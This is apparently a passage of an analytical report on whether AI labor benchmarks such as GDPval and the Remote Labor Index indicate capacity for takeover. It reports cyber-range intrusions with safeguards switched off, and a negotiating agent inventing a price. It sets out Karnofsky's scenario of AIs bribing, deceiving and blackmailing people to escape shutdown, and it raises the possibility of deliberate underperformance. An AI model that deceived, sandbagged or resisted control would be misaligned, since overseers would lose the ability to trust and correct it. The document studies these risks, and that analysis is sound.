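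When AI systems represent both sides, researchers can control the counterparty more closely. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents acting for consumers search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, while other agents act for the businesses. The simulation is used to measure how much people gain from such a market and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. Because the environment is open-source, anyone can test the effect of opposition by keeping the buyer's agent the same and replacing an honest seller with a dishonest one.

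However, an AI counterparty may be too friendly to provide much opposition. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained with one another on behalf of people. One agent, about to make a deal with "a fellow Claude", wrote, "This feels cosmically correct." An agent that responds this warmly to the other side probably won't bargain hard. Two copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots, so an agent that does well against its own copies could still do badly against other opponents.

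### Networks with and without defenders

Organized resistance is easiest to study in computer security, because companies employ people to detect and remove intruders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI later found that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a previously unsolved range, in 3 of 10.

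The ranges behind AISI's April result had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

The next ranges were harder. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls, where the designers had not deliberately left any route open. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, without human help, by finding routes the designers had not planned. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public would not get the same results.

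Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. That suggests a true success rate of at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But a setup mistake had given the model a head start, and no security team was watching.

Zero Energy therefore tests fixed defenses. In the route game, a fixed defense, like a locked door, lowers the chance of success on a route before the agent arrives. Fixed defenses can be very effective, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show, but they don't change as the AI tries one approach after another. A security team can notice the first failed attempts, work out what the intruder wants and close the route it is about to use.

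Even a modest chance of detection could greatly reduce an attack's chance of success. If a team had a 20% chance of noticing the attack in any given hour and always stopped it once they did, an attack lasting 5 hours 18 minutes would finish only about 31% of the time. The 20% is illustrative, since nobody has published the real detection rate. A model that knew people were watching might also work more quietly or wait for a holiday weekend. AISI's tests provide little evidence about either behavior, because the models had no reason to hide.

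Low cost helps attackers. Suppose a real security team stopped 95% of attacks. At $50 each, attacks on 50 similar companies would cost $2,500 and have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the outcomes were independent. An attacker who doesn't mind which company it breaks into can look for the weakest defender, but one who needs to get into a particular network has to beat that network's defenders, who may be using the same AI models to search for intruders.

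RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests on passive, vulnerable systems may soon be too easy and that evaluators probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Tests with such defenders are much more complex and expensive. RAND also saw one AI model exploit another model's earlier progress, which saved it time and money. A test would miss this if it restored the network after every run or never required defenders to clean up after an earlier break-in.

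AISI has said it wants to simulate networks with intrusion detection and real-time responses to attacks, but it doesn't seem to have published results from any yet. The best public evidence on AI attacks in late 2026 therefore shows that leading models can get past strong fixed defenses, but it doesn't show how well they would do against people trying to stop them.

### Whether a labor index could include opponents

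A supporter of labor measures could reply that a lot of paid work already involves opponents. Salespeople compete for the same customers, traders try to profit from one another's mistakes, and litigators face opposing lawyers who look for holes in their arguments. If AI systems learn to do these jobs, measures of paid work should reflect that.

Some benchmarks already cover fields where other agents resist, which is a good objection to the claim that labor measures can't include opposition. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, present 206 tasks in fields such as law, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, rather than following each field's share of GDP as GDPval does.

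But a task can come from a contested field without involving an opponent. GDPval includes lawyers' work, yet no opposing lawyer answers the AI's brief. Similarly, when an AI tests a trading strategy on last year's prices, its purchases don't push prices up, and nobody copies the strategy or trades against it. METR's tasks also rarely included opponents who exploit weak play.

To measure contested work, an index would need opponents who can respond to what the AI does. It would also need many rounds, because the outcome of a single case or sale depends heavily on luck. Telling a 60% win rate apart from an even match takes about 100 rounds. If each round were a negotiation that took a human opponent two hours, testing one AI system would take 200 hours of human time, more than grading it on the whole Remote Labor Index.

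However, repeating the test changes it, because people learn from earlier rounds. In the route game, an agent that always takes route A might succeed 90% of the time against opponents who have never met it, but 10% of the time once they know its habits. Both results would be useful, but averaging them would hide the difference. Researchers could measure the first by using new opponents in each round, and the second by having the same opponents play repeatedly.

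Some of the contests would also be unfair, since a lawyer with a strong case may win with poor arguments. To correct for this, researchers could run every case twice and have the AI and its opponent swap sides, much as bridge tournaments have different pairs play the same cards. They would also have to decide whether dishonest wins count. An index that scored agents on the lowest purchase price would have given Opus 5.5 credit for the soda price it invented.

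The score would have to specify the opponent, because "wins 60% of contract disputes" is hard to interpret without knowing who the AI faced. Another researcher could test a claim such as "wins 60% of contract disputes against lawyers with five years' experience, who know they are facing an AI and have had a day to prepare." AI opponents would be cheaper than human ones, but they would have to stay the same for scores to remain comparable, and they would become easier to beat as developers learned their weaknesses.

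An Elo score could not replace that description because it reduces each player's strength to one number. If an AI beat aggressive negotiators but lost to patient ones, its rating would depend on how many of each it faced.

Most contested jobs would still involve only competition under rules, with some deception. A judge limits what the opposing lawyer can do, an exchange sets the terms for trades, and a customer who distrusts a salesperson can leave. Nobody in these cases normally tries to shut the AI down. Security work is the main exception, since companies already pay teams to watch for intruders, lock accounts and disconnect machines. Researchers building an index could hire such a team for a week, tell it that an AI was coming, and record how often the AI got through.

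## What a labor score says about the ability to take over

A score on the Remote Labor Index gives some evidence about whether an AI system could take over, but it doesn't settle the question, because gaining control over people takes more than good work. A system that completed 95% of the projects might be able to do nearly any job that people do on a computer, which would be some reason to think it could take over. A score of 5% would be some reason to worry less.

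### From remote work to defeating humanity

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI no smarter than people could be enough to take over. He assumes a system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. There would be more than 100 copies for every member of the US armed forces.

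The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as rebels often do before a revolution. The AIs could bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or make a company believe that its computers were doing ordinary work. From these safe places they could develop weapons or break into other computers. Karnofsky discussed takeover by AIs of only human ability again in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

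A near-perfect automation rate would support only part of Karnofsky's argument. He assumes an AI that can do everything a remote worker does, including managing people and dealing with strangers. The index excludes teamwork and contact with clients, and hundreds of millions of AIs would need a great deal of both to take over.

The earnings are also less certain than they look. Upwork's figures imply that clients spent about $930 million on the whole site in the third quarter of 2026. If 300 million copies split all of it equally, each would earn about $3 in three months. They would need other sources of income, such as Karnofsky's examples of financial trading and new technology. But a few thousand copies could comfortably cover their costs with a tiny share of the freelance market, and Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of safe property would be enough to start with.

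The later steps involve opposition, which the labor benchmarks don't test. If AI could do all remote work, the people defending against a takeover would have hundreds of millions of AI workers too. Karnofsky argues that this wouldn't help if the AIs shared goals that differed from ours and were willing to work together. Otherwise, better AI workers might strengthen the defense as much as the attack.

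A very high score would therefore be good evidence that an AI had many of the skills needed to take over, but much weaker evidence that it could use them to defeat people. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions AIs "capable of all remote work or of overthrowing governments" as possibilities within a year. Listing these separately makes sense because the first could arrive well before the second.

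### Low scores and uneven abilities

A low score on the Remote Labor Index is some evidence that an AI couldn't take over, because many of the early failures came from not checking work or not finishing it, and both would hurt any long plan. But the automation rate is an average over very different skills, so an AI with a low rate could still be very good at a few of them. If the index's 23 categories were the same size, an AI that was perfect in two of them and useless in the rest would score about 9%.

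Hacking matters more for takeover than video editing, and AI's abilities in the two have advanced at different rates. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the best published automation rate was 4.2%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

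The jump was in exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It is less clear how much the model improved at finding flaws. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and Epoch AI notes that higher spending could explain the rise. In curl, a code library that experts had already checked extensively, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

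One of the benchmarks contains 405 programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and it measures success partly by how much simulated money the AI steals. Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested. An AI that could do this to programs now in use might not need to sell its work to get money, though new flaws would be harder to find than ones that thieves had already used.

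Nobody appears to have published a Remote Labor Index score for Mythos Preview, so the 4.2% belongs to a different model. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, allows a better comparison because, as Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models of the same version are one underlying model with different safeguards. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 to be modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The model was among the best in the world at writing exploits, but in the same summer Fable 5 failed 84% of the freelance projects, which means a client would have rejected that work.

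But Fable 5 also completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as any other model tested by July. The labor score was a reasonable guide to which model was strongest overall, though it poorly reflected how dangerous that model's strongest skill was.

An AI can also pay people to do work it can't do well itself. For example, an AI that is bad at animation but has a few hundred dollars could hire the freelancer who made the reference deliverable.

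A low score can still be evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of AI systems unable to take over would score below 10%, and that 30% of systems able to take over would too, because their strengths lie elsewhere. A score below 10% would then cut the odds that a system could take over to a third of what they were. Someone who had put the chance at 10% would lower it to about 3.6%. That reduction would be useful, but not nearly enough to stop worrying. It also wouldn't last long, given that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

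### Power that people have to grant

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ability leads to power so directly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a separate species. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes their disagreement with people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Those people expect more capable AI to become more powerful almost inevitably, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends largely on institutions, incentives and regulation.

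Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence were the ability to achieve your goals in many areas, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came from the people and institutions that carried out his orders, which no test of his own work would have measured.

An AI's power depends on what it has access to, which a labor score doesn't measure. A mediocre AI that controls a bank's payments has much more power than one that scores 95% on a labor index but runs on an isolated computer. Labor scores are still relevant because people give AI systems access when they do good work. Epoch AI, for example, partly automated its basic charts once a model could usually make acceptable ones. A rising labor score suggests that companies will soon have more reason to give AI access, although it doesn't show how much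 they will give.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still considers the framework correct, unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but argues that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because widespread use of a technology depends on more than what it can do.

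*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems logically right. The early spread of AI through offices is evidence about how organizations adopt useful tools, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the tools began to pursue their own goals.

### Giving up control voluntarily

AI might gain control without a plan that anyone opposes. Companies and governments could hand over one decision after another to AI systems because each step saved money, until people no longer controlled much of importance. This is often called gradual disempowerment. Karnofsky also expects that people will do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, by using it in company decisions, vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones.

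Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument in "Control Inversion," summarized in Import AI (2025). He warns that as AI becomes more general and autonomous, it will act less like a tool that gives people power and more like something that absorbs it. The process would become a takeover when people wanted control back and couldn't get it.

Labor measures are more relevant to this path than hacking tests because they show when delegation becomes profitable. The GDPval cost analysis also suggests why people might stop supervising AI. Once an AI is good enough, checking its work takes up most of the time a task still requires, so a company that insists on checking may lose business to one that doesn't.

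Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control, which suggests the reply that handing over work is different from handing over authority. A company that hires an outside accounting firm can still dismiss it. Laws can require human approval for important decisions, and companies that are liable for mistakes have their own reasons to require it. If adoption is slow, people also have time to notice problems and change the rules.

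The disagreement is largely about whether people could reverse the process. A company may keep the legal right to switch off its AI but have no accountants left who understand the books. The company could then lose control even if the AI didn't resist, because stopping would cost too much. If the AI did resist, the last step would involve opposition, but the AI would start with far more access than an intruder has.

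A labor score measures how tempting it is to delegate work to AI, but not whether people could take that work back. More direct evidence of that would be the share of important decisions that AI makes without human review, or how well an organization manages during a planned week without its AI systems. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't measure either of these.

### What forecasters use

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has relied more on time horizons than on labor scores. Its original model used METR's horizons to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of newer horizon data. Redwood Research's *AIs can now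 often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also cites fast growth in horizons as a reason for changing a forecast.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought the method had "huge weaknesses". They were unsure what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They preferred uplift and assumed that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. An AI that makes programmers 1.5 times as fast would then make them 2 times as fast after one doubling, 3 times after two and 5 times after three.

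Cotra raised a related problem with long horizons in an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence. Most projects that take a person a year consist of shorter pieces that a team could divide up. If so, AIs that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some acting as managers. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A takeover would be harder to split up in advance than a software project, because opponents could force the AIs to change the plan.

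The forecast timelines shortened sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their evidence includes research skill, self-reported productivity and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, but not GDPval or the Remote Labor Index.

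This is a little surprising, because Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that can automate all white-collar work, giving it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The omission makes more sense if AI research is automated first. Automated researchers could then quickly improve AI at everything else, and current scores in animation or bookkeeping would be of little use in predicting when that would happen.

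### METR's estimate of faster research

The biggest influence on the November forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7.

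The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, a limitation time horizons share. METR also saw stronger evidence, but the public can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's team found most informative.

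If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, then

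speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor)

so a speedup of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. A labor benchmark would come closer to measuring the tenfold gain than the twofold one, and the twofold one is what determines how soon more dangerous models arrive.

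### What safety thresholds depend on

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In Cotra's summary, the July 2026 version has two conditions. The first is that overall progress in AI abilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. The second is that AI, rather than more computing power or other resources, plausibly caused the increase. Neither condition includes a labor score or a time horizon.

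Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic has used a different kind of evidence about work. Its February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey about using its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the survey was little help in judging the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

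No developer appears to have a safety threshold that depends on a GDPval score or an automation rate. That seems reasonable for risks such as hacking, where a direct test is far more informative than an average that includes unrelated work such as logo design. The gap is more serious for gradual delegation, which could continue for years without triggering a threshold for weapons, hacking or research speed.

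The concern about research speed may already be affecting decisions. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns.

### Ability and inclination

None of these scores measures what an AI would try to do. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the AI a goal and measure how well the AI achieves it. A trustworthy AI and one waiting for a chance to seize power could design the same engagement ring and get the same score. In Karnofsky's scenario, the hostile AIs mostly do their jobs well, because doing so increases their numbers and influence. He deliberately leaves aside why they would be hostile.

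A low score is reassuring only if the AI tried its best, and an AI that wanted to seem harmless could do poor work on purpose. Nothing suggests that this explains the failures in the Remote Labor Index, which look like genuine trouble with pictures, sound and professional software.

Anthropic assesses the risk that a model will act against people's wishes separately from whether it has crossed capability thresholds. It rated this risk as low for Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for accelerating research. Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the risk rating and rejected the conclusion about the threshold.
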